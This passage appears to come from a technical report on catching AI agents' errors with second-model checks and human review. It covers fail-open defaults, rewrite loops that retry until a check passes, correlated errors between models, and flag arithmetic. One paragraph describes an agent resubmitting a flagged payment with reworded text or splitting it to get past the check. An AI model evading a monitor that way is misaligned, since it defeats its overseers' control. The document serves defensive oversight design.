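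When an action needs approval, the toolkit records it instead of carrying it out. The program saves its state and stops. A person can approve or reject the action later, and the program continues from the same point. A change to a database can wait in a separate copy, as a later section explains. OpenAI's guide also recommends refusing the action if the review times out.

The sample code in that guide prints "Approval required" and then approves every waiting action without asking anyone. It is only meant to demonstrate the mechanism. If a developer copied it into a payment system, the code would release flagged payments without the manager ever seeing them.

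### Faults that let the check clear

The most direct fault is to record a failed check as agreement. The two hackathon systems mentioned earlier did this, and a widely available library of ready-made checks does something similar by default. The library's introduction, OpenAI's *Quickstart*, explains that if a check cannot run, for example because its settings name a model that doesn't exist, the program continues and the result shows that the check was not triggered. A check that ran and found nothing gives the same value. An operator who mistypes a model's name could therefore go for months without a flag and conclude that the payments are in good order.

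OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe mode" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure mode". But in Fail-Safe Union, a failed call normally leads to a hold. An operator can't tell from the name what a product does when a check fails, and has to test it.

A similar fault can turn "unclear" into a release. Handschuh and colleagues examined the code of a comparison system in which a model judged an answer and could reply yes, no or unclear. Before the reply reached the rules, another piece of code searched the answer for certain wording and changed "unclear" to yes or no, so the rules received only the altered verdict. In the payment example, such code could release a payment the second model was unsure about, and the record would show that doubt only in a note, if at all. Handschuh and colleagues recommend moving any such correction into the rules, where a reviewer can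 see it. A correction that can only make the outcome stricter can be another source in the union.

A check can also run properly without having any effect. Handschuh and colleagues call this a *decorative check*, where the program computes and stores a result that nothing depends on. Software defaults can make this easy to do by accident. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation stops the program unless the developer chooses otherwise. A similar library, described in Mend's *Enforcement*, by default returns the violation as a result and doesn't stop anything. Mend's *Error handling* describes a separate mark for checks that failed to run, which is an improvement on recording them as untriggered. But the request can still continue, so the developer has to write code that reads the mark.

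The legal-compliance agent has this kind of gap at its last step. When it refers a case to a person, it creates a record with a summary, a priority and the status "pending human review". It prints the record and returns it to the calling program, but doesn't store it or add it to anyone's queue. If the calling program does nothing with the record, nobody reviews the case.

A check whose result no rule reads leaves the baseline unchanged by itself, but it does harm if the company relies on it and cuts back the manager's reviews. Handschuh and colleagues suggest finding such checks by drawing a diagram of which results each rule reads and looking for results with no arrow leading out.

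### Rewriting until the check passes

The legal-compliance agent's loop of up to three rewrites, described earlier, is also a fault, and the hardest to recognise because it looks like an improvement. A version passes if it scores above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each failure, the rewriting model receives the text and an explanation of what was wrong.

If a rewrite removes the problem, the loop has done its job. The danger is an output that stays wrong through every rewrite, in a way that the check notices only some of the time. Let q be the probability that the check misses the error on one try. If the tries are independent, the probability that the output passes at least once in n tries is

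1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.4 and four tries, one for the original and one for each of three rewrites, the chance that an error gets past the check at least once is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A check that catches 60% of such errors on a single try therefore stops only 13% of them over four. Even a check that misses one error in ten on a single try would let through 34% after four tries.

The tries may not be independent. At the other extreme, the check might always miss the same 40% of these errors and always catch the rest, so more tries would change nothing and 40% would get through. The result could also be worse than 87%, because the rewriting model is given what the check flagged and may remove the suspicious wording but leave the error. If this raised the probability of a miss from 0.4 on the first try to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the next three, about 96% of the errors would get through.

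The program in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* differs slightly from this calculation. It scores the unchanged original twice before the first rewrite, and it decides whether to involve a person before it scores the third rewrite. A bad text therefore has four chances to avoid review, two for the original and one for each of the first two rewrites. The paper acknowledges both flaws.

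Scoring the same text again can change the result because the scores vary. In a stability test, one acceptable text scored 0.95 three times and 0.88 twice, so with a threshold of 0.90 it would have passed three times and failed twice. The paper's 15 test texts all scored far from the threshold of 0.80, so they do not show how often this would happen in practice. The paper also did not test the rewriting, or whether a rewritten text keeps its original meaning.

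The same model writes the new version and scores it, though with different instructions. Handschuh and colleagues list this kind of arrangement among their failure patterns, because a model that makes an error can also miss it when judging the result. Their system for drafting rules also gives a model several attempts, but it tests each draft on cases the model can't see. A person then decides whether to adopt a draft that passes.

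To keep the check flag-only, the program has to make the first flag binding. Once any version is flagged, the case goes to the manager, who can also see the rewrites as suggestions. Repeated checks make a miss less likely. If four independent checks each miss a wrong payment with probability 0.4, and any flag leads to a hold, about 2.6% of wrong payments (0.4⁴) get through. Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct payments, four independent checks together flag 18.5% of them.

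An agent can create the same loop even if nobody programmed one. After a flag, it might submit the payment again with a plainer purpose line, or split it into two smaller payments. The program should attach the flag to the invoice, so that any later proposal to pay the same invoice also waits for the manager.

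## How many errors does a second model catch, and which ones does it share?

Those calculations used made-up miss rates. In published tests, model reviewers have caught anywhere from a fifth of the errors to nearly all of them. Much of the difference comes from whether the reviewer had the documents that expose the error. How often the reviewer makes mistakes on the same cases as the model it checks also matters, but is harder to measure.

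### Plausible is weaker than correct

An output can make sense given its inputs, and so pass a plausibility check, and still be wrong. Suppose a fraudster emails the company new bank details for Furui Bearings, and the agent uses them. The payment has the right payee, the right amount and an account number of the right length, so it looks exactly like a correct payment.

Invented citations can look just as normal. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found fabricated references in 53 of them, all of which had passed peer review.

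The gap is easiest to see in formal mathematics, where software can fully verify a statement's form. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs written in its own language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate textbook statements into Lean. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean accepted the translation as well formed. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translated statement is false: the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity. One of the two model graders and one of the three human reviewers gave the translation full marks.

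*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined whether models' explanations for their answers help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five sets of questions, larger and more heavily trained models answered far more questions correctly, but their explanations were no more help in spotting the wrong answers. Adding outside information about the subject did help. For a payment check, this suggests that the invoice and the policy files are more useful than the agent's explanation for the payment.

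### What the check needs to see

Errors differ in where they show, as these examples from supplier payments illustrate.

| Where the error shows | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the output itself | The due date is earlier than the invoice date | The output |
| Only against the source | The amount exceeds the limit in a change notice | The output and the right documents |
| In neither | A fraudster's account number has also got into the supplier records | Information from outside, such as a call to the supplier |

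*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a checker can detect only by comparing the answer with its source. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A second model that saw only the answer found no error in any of three runs. When the same model also received the passages, it flagged the answer.

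They also tested three models on a large collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored much lower without the document than the cheapest did with it. A company should therefore make sure the check receives the documents before it pays for a better model.

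In another of their tests, giving the check only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the sensitivity it had with the full source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered sensitivity by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. In the Furui case, the outdated January policy would be such a document.

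Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, a vendor in this field. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they wrote down in advance and then tested met the numerical standard they had set. The comparison with and without documents is better supported than their theory because its labels come from existing public datasets.

When the facts are public, a model's training can partly replace the missing source. *HALLMARK* tested how well twelve language models could judge from memory whether citations were valid. Some of the false citations were invented, and others were real citations with altered details. The table shows results for four of the models, one of which was also tested with database searches, and for a simple program that looks up each citation's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication.

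| Check | False citations flagged | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek were level on sensitivity, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many valid citations. The top-ranked checker changes if a real paper cited with the wrong conference name doesn't count as a false citation.

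Most of the valid citations were to papers from major conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the models had probably seen in training. Most models flagged too many papers that appeared after their training ended. A company's supplier records are even less likely to be in a model's training data, so a check on account numbers can't rely on what the model learned in training.

Access to a source can also cause false alarms. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a citation as soon as one database search found nothing. *HALLMARK* also reports a setup in which a fixed program did the searches and passed only unresolved citations to GPT-5.1. This setup caught 97.4% of the false citations and flagged 3.9% of the valid ones. The program was developed alongside the test, so *HALLMARK* treats these rates as an upper bound.

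### Detection rates in tests and in practice

The highest detection rates tend to come from errors that researchers planted. In the pilot by Handschuh and colleagues described earlier, gpt-oss:20b, a small open model, caught the planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews. But those reviews covered only ten different contradictions. A model that catches 75% of such contradictions would catch all of a random ten about once in 18 trials, so the pilot can't rule out a fairly high miss rate. In a separate study that Handschuh and colleagues report, model reviews mostly overlooked rules that were missing altogether.

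There are larger tests in radiology, where an error in a scan report can affect treatment. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review of the field, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors that researchers had planted in 200 reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior doctors. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1. The senior radiologists' rate is consistent with *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, which notes that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors that matter to patients.

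GPT-4 did much worse on reports from ordinary practice. In an experiment cited by *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, GPT-4 read 10,000 real reports, and only 6% of its flags were correct, mainly because real errors are rare (the next section gives the arithmetic). GPT-4 is several generations old, but a later study was also discouraging. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested both models without giving them worked examples.

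A specialised model can do better on real errors. *RadCLARE* describes a checker trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. Experts had found 506 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen reports. The checker caught 437 of them, or 86.4%, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. Few companies have 1.4 million of their own documents to train on, and a checker trained on one hospital system's reports may not work as well elsewhere.

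Some errors in a report can't be found by reading it, such as when it consistently says "left" but the scan shows a problem on the right. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a prototype that looked for confusions of left and right in 898 flagged reports. It classified 97.4% correctly from questions about the text and 98.3% when it could also query the image, a difference of about eight reports. Most of these confusions evidently showed in the text, but the text-only version couldn't find the rest.

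Omissions are similarly hard to catch because nothing in the text looks suspicious. It helps to list in advance what the output must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a summary of a hospital stay should include, and several language models voted on whether each fact was there. The models' agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single human expert reached 0.67. This method can't catch the omission of an important fact that the clinicians forgot to list.

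The Lean translations can be used to estimate how often second checks catch a model's own mistakes and how often they reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that produced 198 translations in well-formed Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded every translation, and a low grade from either meant rejection. They rejected 67, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed that 54 of these were wrong. An expert examined 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong. If those 70 are typical, the two models together caught roughly 90% of the wrong translations and rejected about 9% of the correct ones.

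Zhang and colleagues then had two newer models re-examine rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean, judged each translation first. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the translation after being shown that verdict, and its own verdict was final if only one of the two models found an error. This procedure flagged 47 (82.5%) of the 57 translations that most human reviewers considered wrong. It also flagged four of the 12 that they considered correct, although checks in Lean confirmed that two of those four did contain errors.

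GPT-6.1 Sol alone found 46 of the 57, so the additional model made almost no difference to the final verdict. It made more difference when a flag from either model counted, as it would in a flag-only design. Together the models then found 54 of the 57 and wrongly flagged seven of the 12 correct translations. That is seven more errors found than under the final verdict, with three more false alarms. The result is attractive, but 12 correct translations are too few to show how many false alarms to expect in regular use. GPT-5.2 had also already rejected all 69 translations, so the rates may differ for unselected work.

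### The same model again, or a different one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by the same model with one review by each of two different models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Four of the ten review arrangements used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Song ran each arrangement 90 times, for 900 review sessions.

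Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). The 95% interval for this gain of 14 percentage points runs from 6.7 to 22.0.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces with no failed sessions, they matched 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair matched 82. The difference of 4.1 points is not statistically significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Song's experiment therefore can't show whether the mixed pair beat two Claude reviews because its members were different or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

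A single review found much less, averaging from 20.0% of the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 39.8% for GPT-5.4. In every arrangement, roughly two-thirds or more of the reviewer's findings matched no planted error. Some may have been real errors that nobody planted. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 unmatched findings by the other models to gaps in the reviewer's training, and in 136 of these the reviewer had claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Reviewers of citations made the same kind of mistake with recent papers.

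The highest-scoring reviewer also depended on the type of work. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude, but on code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of matched errors only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Missing functions were harder to detect than factual errors. Claude in a fresh session caught 19% of missing functions and 48% of factual errors, while GPT-5.4 caught 21% and 58%.

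These results need caution because Song is the only author and nobody has manually audited the program that matched findings to errors. The program could credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if the finding described a different problem. It also compared words with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Records of the Claude reviews don't include the raw output, and Song excluded one set because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

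The size of the gain also varied between runs. Mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline comparison uses the highest figure in each range. Song also repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark and found a gain of 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Using a mixed pair is therefore promising, but its benefit is unsettled. The case for a weak second model is poor, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

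The Lean translations are some evidence that a model can catch many of its own errors. The agent that produced them ran on GPT-5.2, which was also one of the two judges. GPT-5.2 gave a low grade to 64 of the 67 rejected translations, so Gemini, the other judge, added only three rejections. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. A second judge from another company catches few additional errors if it is more lenient than the first.

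Asking the same model to look again in the same conversation seems to be a bad use of a second call. In Song's test, a second pass in the same conversation found fewer of the errors than a fresh session did (22.7% against 27.1%), and a smaller share of its findings were correct. It was the only arrangement that differed significantly from the fresh session on a score combining both measures.

In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, the second pass that never changed a decision also used the same model as the first. The program triggered it when the model, gpt-5.4-mini, reported low or medium confidence or used a word such as "unclear". The second prompt added a separate classifier's scores and asked the model to reconsider.

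The paper calls the absence of any change decisive evidence against having language models select their own uncertain cases for a second look. That claim is too strong for a test of one small model with its randomness switched off. The software could also have contributed to the result, because it stored each answer under the paper, the condition, the classifier's label and the model's name. Unless it treated the two passes as separate conditions, the second call would have returned the stored first answer.

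### Why an accurate checker can miss many errors

A second model that is right on 93% of cases may catch far fewer than 93% of the first model's errors, because both models tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. On a hard invoice, the relevant limit might be in an easily overlooked change notice. Two models each get 98% of the easy invoices right and 50% of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Assume the second model flags an error by the first exactly when it would have got that invoice right itself.

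| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| First model's errors | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Errors the checker catches | 17.6 | 25 | 42.6 |
| Errors it misses | 0.4 | 25 | 25.4 |

Each model is right on 93.2% of the invoices, but the checker catches only 42.6 of the first model's 68 errors, or about 63%. If the two models' errors were unrelated across all 1,000 invoices, the checker would miss fewer than five. It misses about 25, nearly all on hard invoices.

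The general formula shows where the extra misses come from. Let e₁ be the first model's probability of error on a particular invoice and e₂ the checker's. The share of the first model's errors that the checker misses is

mean(e₁ × e₂) / mean(e₁) = mean(e₂) + cov(e₁, e₂) / mean(e₁).

The covariance, cov(e₁, e₂), measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together across invoices. In the example, the checker's own error rate contributes 6.8 percentage points to the miss rate, and the covariance contributes 30.5. The two models do not influence each other, but the covariance is still positive because some invoices are harder for both.

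Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checker. One that gets every easy invoice right, but still only half of the hard ones, is 95.0% accurate and catches 63.2% of the errors, hardly more than before. Another that gets 98% of the easy invoices and 75% of the hard ones right is only slightly more accurate, at 95.7%, but catches 81% of the errors.

Song's reviewers show a similar pattern. In the headline comparison, the Claude review matched 56 of the 150 errors and the GPT-5.4 review matched 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. Some of the planted errors were evidently hard for either model to find, although the unaudited matching program could also have failed to credit both reviews for finding the same error.

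*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) applies this reasoning to a series of checks. It gives each of the first model's errors its own probability, α, of getting past a check, instead of using one miss rate for all errors. In the invoice example, α is 0.02 for the 18 easy errors and 0.5 for the 50 hard ones. A second independent check would reduce the misses from about 25 to about 12.5, and a third to just over six. But if five of the hard errors had an α of 1, because every available model makes the same mistake, no number of checks could catch more than 63 of the 68.

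The paper therefore requires a checker to be measured on the first model's own errors. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones the first model tends to make. Planted errors, including Song's, don't show whether it will catch those. An organisation's correction history is a better source of test errors. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 reports with records of how staff had modified them, so they had errors that arose in practice.

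### How alike are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

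Models from the same company made more similar errors than others. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

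Suppose the checker in the invoice example works out its own answer and flags every disagreement. It then also catches errors where both models are wrong but give different answers. If the models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker catches about 78% of the errors instead of 63%. It also flags about 43 of the 932 correct outputs, because its own answer is wrong in those cases. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so this checker catches no extra errors.

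When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever it was mistaken. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the old checker can therefore expect more needless flags. For example, when GPT-5.2 graded Lean translations by two newer models, a later review found that only four of its 54 rejections were for real errors.

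A question that every model gets wrong may have a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. It found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option, and in six of them the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most of the 160 questions had a sound answer key, though, so most of these shared errors were genuine.

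More recent models still share mistakes, at least in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When some of the models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A flag-only check doesn't take a vote, so a minority of models can still catch an error. The best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, and no model was right on 1.6%, so at least one of the other 14 had the right answer on about five-sixths of the best model's errors. An operator who flagged every disagreement would catch those errors but, with 14 checkers, some of them weak, would also send a great many correct answers to a person.

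Leniency is another reason, besides shared mistakes, to avoid a closely related checker. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims among AI agents, cites research in which models that judged other models' work favoured the output of related models. Such a checker would miss errors beyond those it would have made itself. Text in the checked material can also mislead the checker.

The errors that fixed rules miss may overlap much less with those a model misses. Handschuh and colleagues report on a hackathon project that used Apertus, a small open model, and checks in ordinary code to decide whether to pay invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that the company must not pay, the model alone would have paid 178 and the code checks alone 89. If their misses had been unrelated, about 53 invoices would have got past both, but none did. The combination held seven of 200 legitimate invoices,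 while the model alone held two.

On another set, which the developers ran blind before they added further checks, the model missed 337 of 600 bad invoices and the code missed 174. The two tended to miss different invoices. Only 29 got past both, compared with about 98 if their misses had been unrelated. So although the model missed more than half of the bad invoices, it caught 145 of the 174 that the code missed. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the project's files and did not rerun the tests, and real fraud may be less tidy than synthetic invoices.

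## How many flags will there be, and how many errors remain?

An operator needs only three numbers to work out how many flags to expect: the share of outputs that are wrong (p), the share of wrong outputs the check flags (its sensitivity, s), and the share of correct outputs it flags (its false-alarm rate, f).

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day that would take effect without review, and 2% of them are wrong. The check flags 120 of the 200 wrong outputs (a sensitivity of 60%) and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 5%). Staff therefore receive 610 flags a day, of which 120 (19.7%) mark actual errors. The 9,390 unflagged outputs still contain 80 errors, a rate of 0.85%.

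### The formulas

In general,

share of outputs flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f,

flag precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

error rate among unflagged outputs = p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by s/f, and silence multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). Here the odds start at 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 12, which gives 12 to 49, or a 19.7% probability of an error. Silence multiplies the starting odds by 0.42, a smaller change, so an operator learns much less from silence than from a flag.

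The 0.85% is also an average over easy and hard cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, a checker that raised no false alarms would leave errors in about 0.04% of the unflagged easy invoices, but in a third of the unflagged hard ones.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Flags a day | Flag precision | Errors left unflagged | Error rate among unflagged |
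|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 19.7% | 80 | 0.85% |
| p = 0.2% | 511 | 2.3% | 8 | 0.08% |
| p = 10% | 1,050 | 57.1% | 400 | 4.5% |
| s = 90% | 670 | 26.9% | 20 | 0.21% |
| f = 1% | 218 | 55.0% | 80 | 0.82% |

When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines the number of flags. If the agents improve until only 0.2% of their outputs are wrong, staff still get 511 flags a day, but only 12 are correct. The same effect explains why only 6% of GPT-4's flags were correct in the radiology experiment. The check in this example would have the same precision if about one output in 190 were wrong.

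Precision measured in a test can therefore be misleading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, reports a language-model monitor with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its flags are right at the test's error rate of 8.1%, but the formula gives a precision of 26% at an error rate of 2%. An operator should take p from its own ordinary work, since researchers choose the share of errors in a test with planted errors.

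A false-alarm rate of 5% may also be optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether models could identify agents' decisions that users should hear about. Using the paper's own method, GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless samples in one set, and GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly flagged 84% in another. Both rates are rough because each is based on 50 samples. At 12%, the company in the example would get 1,176 false alarms a day.

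### From flags to staff time

At four minutes each, 610 flags take 40.7 hours of staff time a day, or about 20 minutes for each of the 120 errors the check flags. If the agents improve to an error rate of 0.2%, the daily total falls only to 34 hours, and each flagged error takes nearly three hours. A check that was worth the staff time when the company installed it can therefore stop being worth it as the agents improve.

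*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this kind of review for food assistance in the United States. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. In the simulation, an AI system flags possible errors before a payment goes out. Experienced caseworkers spend five minutes on each flag, starting with the cases at highest estimated risk, and then search the riskiest unflagged cases. This brought the error rate below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that had been over the limit. Searching cases in order of risk without AI flags did so in 25, but the review typically cost about seven times as much.

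Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of the flags would be right, but notes that nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors reliably. In the 10,000-output example, reaching 80% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. If only 20% of the flags were right, caseworkers would have to check four times as many flags to find each real error, which could use up much of the cost advantage.

### Crowding out

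Suppose the company already sends 300 other cases a day to a review team with 40 hours of staff time, so each case gets eight minutes. These are the baseline cases (the set B). If the 610 flags join the same queue and the team divides its time equally, each of the 910 cases gets about 2.6 minutes. The flag-only design guarantees that all 300 baseline cases still reach a person, but each gets about a third of the review time it had.

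If a reviewer catches a fixed share of the remaining errors each minute, and 90% of all errors in eight minutes, then the reviewer catches about 53% in 2.6 minutes. If 30 of the 300 baseline cases are wrong, the team caught 27 of them before the check was introduced and now catches 16. It also catches about 64 of the 120 wrong outputs that the check flagged, so it catches more errors in total. But companies usually send their largest or riskiest cases to people. If an error in a baseline case costs more than about six times as much as one in a flagged output, the company is worse off with the check.

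Some evidence suggests that less time leads to worse reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

Reviewers may also stop dividing their time equally. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who weighs the benefit of checking an AI draft against the delay to everything else in the queue. The reviewer checks a draft only if its perceived risk of error is above

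θ / (κ × K),

where θ is the cost of delaying the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then skips drafts with a one-in-four chance of an error, without being lazy or careless. This is a mathematical result, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers.

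A company can reserve time for the baseline cases so that flags don't crowd them out. In the example, those cases need all 40 hours at eight minutes each, so reviewing the flags properly would take another 40.7 hours a day, which means roughly doubling the staff. If the company can't pay for that, it has to reduce the number of flags.

### Adding more checks

Each additional check brings its own false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the combined rate for checks that raise false alarms independently:

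1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ).

Three independent checks that each flag 5% of correct outputs would together flag 14.3% of them, or about 1,398 a day. The total would stay at 490 if all three flagged the same correct outputs, and would rise to 1,470 if no two checks flagged the same one.

Two monitors can flag mostly different harmless requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) combined monitors that each flagged 1% of harmless requests. One pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, together flagged 1.8%, close to the 2% expected with no overlap. The pair missed 108 of the 344 requests it should have caught. With stricter thresholds that limited the pair to flagging at most 1% of harmless requests, it missed 163. Part of the apparent benefit of using two monitors therefore came from flagging more requests.

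An operator running three checks can keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5% by limiting each one to a third of that, about 1.7%. This works however much their false alarms overlap, but each check will then catch fewer errors. The last check may also add little, so its contribution is worth measuring. In *Online Shift Detection*, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes in incoming data, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not improve on that.

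### Choosing a threshold

If the check gives each output a score for how likely it is to be wrong, the operator can choose the score at which it raises a flag. The earlier cost comparison for clearing invoices applies here too, with the cost of the delay, w, added to the cost of the review, h. With L again for the cost of a missed error and d for the share of errors a reviewer catches, a flag is worthwhile if the output's probability of being wrong, r, meets the condition

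r > (h + w) / (d × L).

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for a reviewer who is always right and causes no delay. It also shows that costs rise if the scores are consistently too high or too low.

Suppose a missed error costs 100, a four-minute review costs 3, a delay costs 1, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. Lowering the check's threshold is then worthwhile if more than 4/80, or 5%, of the added flags are right. These added flags are right less often than the average flag. The table compares three settings of the same check.

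| Setting | s | f | Flags a day | Errors missed | Share of added flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 40% | 1% | 178 | 120 | 44.9% |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 610 | 80 | 9.3% |
| Low threshold | 80% | 15% | 1,630 | 40 | 3.9% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 432 flags, of which 40 (9.3%) are right, enough to make them worth reviewing. Moving to the low threshold adds another 1,020, of which only 3.9% are right, so the company should stop at the middle threshold. If a missed error cost 500, the share of correct flags needed to justify review would fall to 1%, and the low threshold would be best. If a longer queue raised the cost of delay from 1 to 5, the required share would rise to 10%, and the company should use the high threshold.

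The formula doesn't account for errors that reviewers introduce into correct outputs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording how often a reviewer changes something that was right. If reviewers did this to 2% of the 490 false alarms, they would spoil about ten correct outputs a day.

Some checks can't be adjusted this finely. Suppose a model scores outputs from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to 3% of the correct ones. Flagging only outputs that score 10 would still produce 294 false alarms a day. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives the general rule behind this limit and suggests setting the false-alarm rate by how much the reviewers can handle. With ten additional staff hours a day, the company could review 150 flags, so even the high threshold would produce slightly too many.

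### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A company may want to promise that at most 2% of its unflagged outputs are wrong. An ordinary threshold doesn't ensure this, but *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to choose one that does. The company collects outputs whose correctness it knows and starts with a threshold that leaves very few of them unflagged. It calculates an upper limit for the error rate among those few. If the limit is below 2%, it tries a threshold that leaves more outputs unflagged, continues until one fails, and then uses the last one that passed. With 95% confidence, the true error rate among unflagged outputs is at most 2%.

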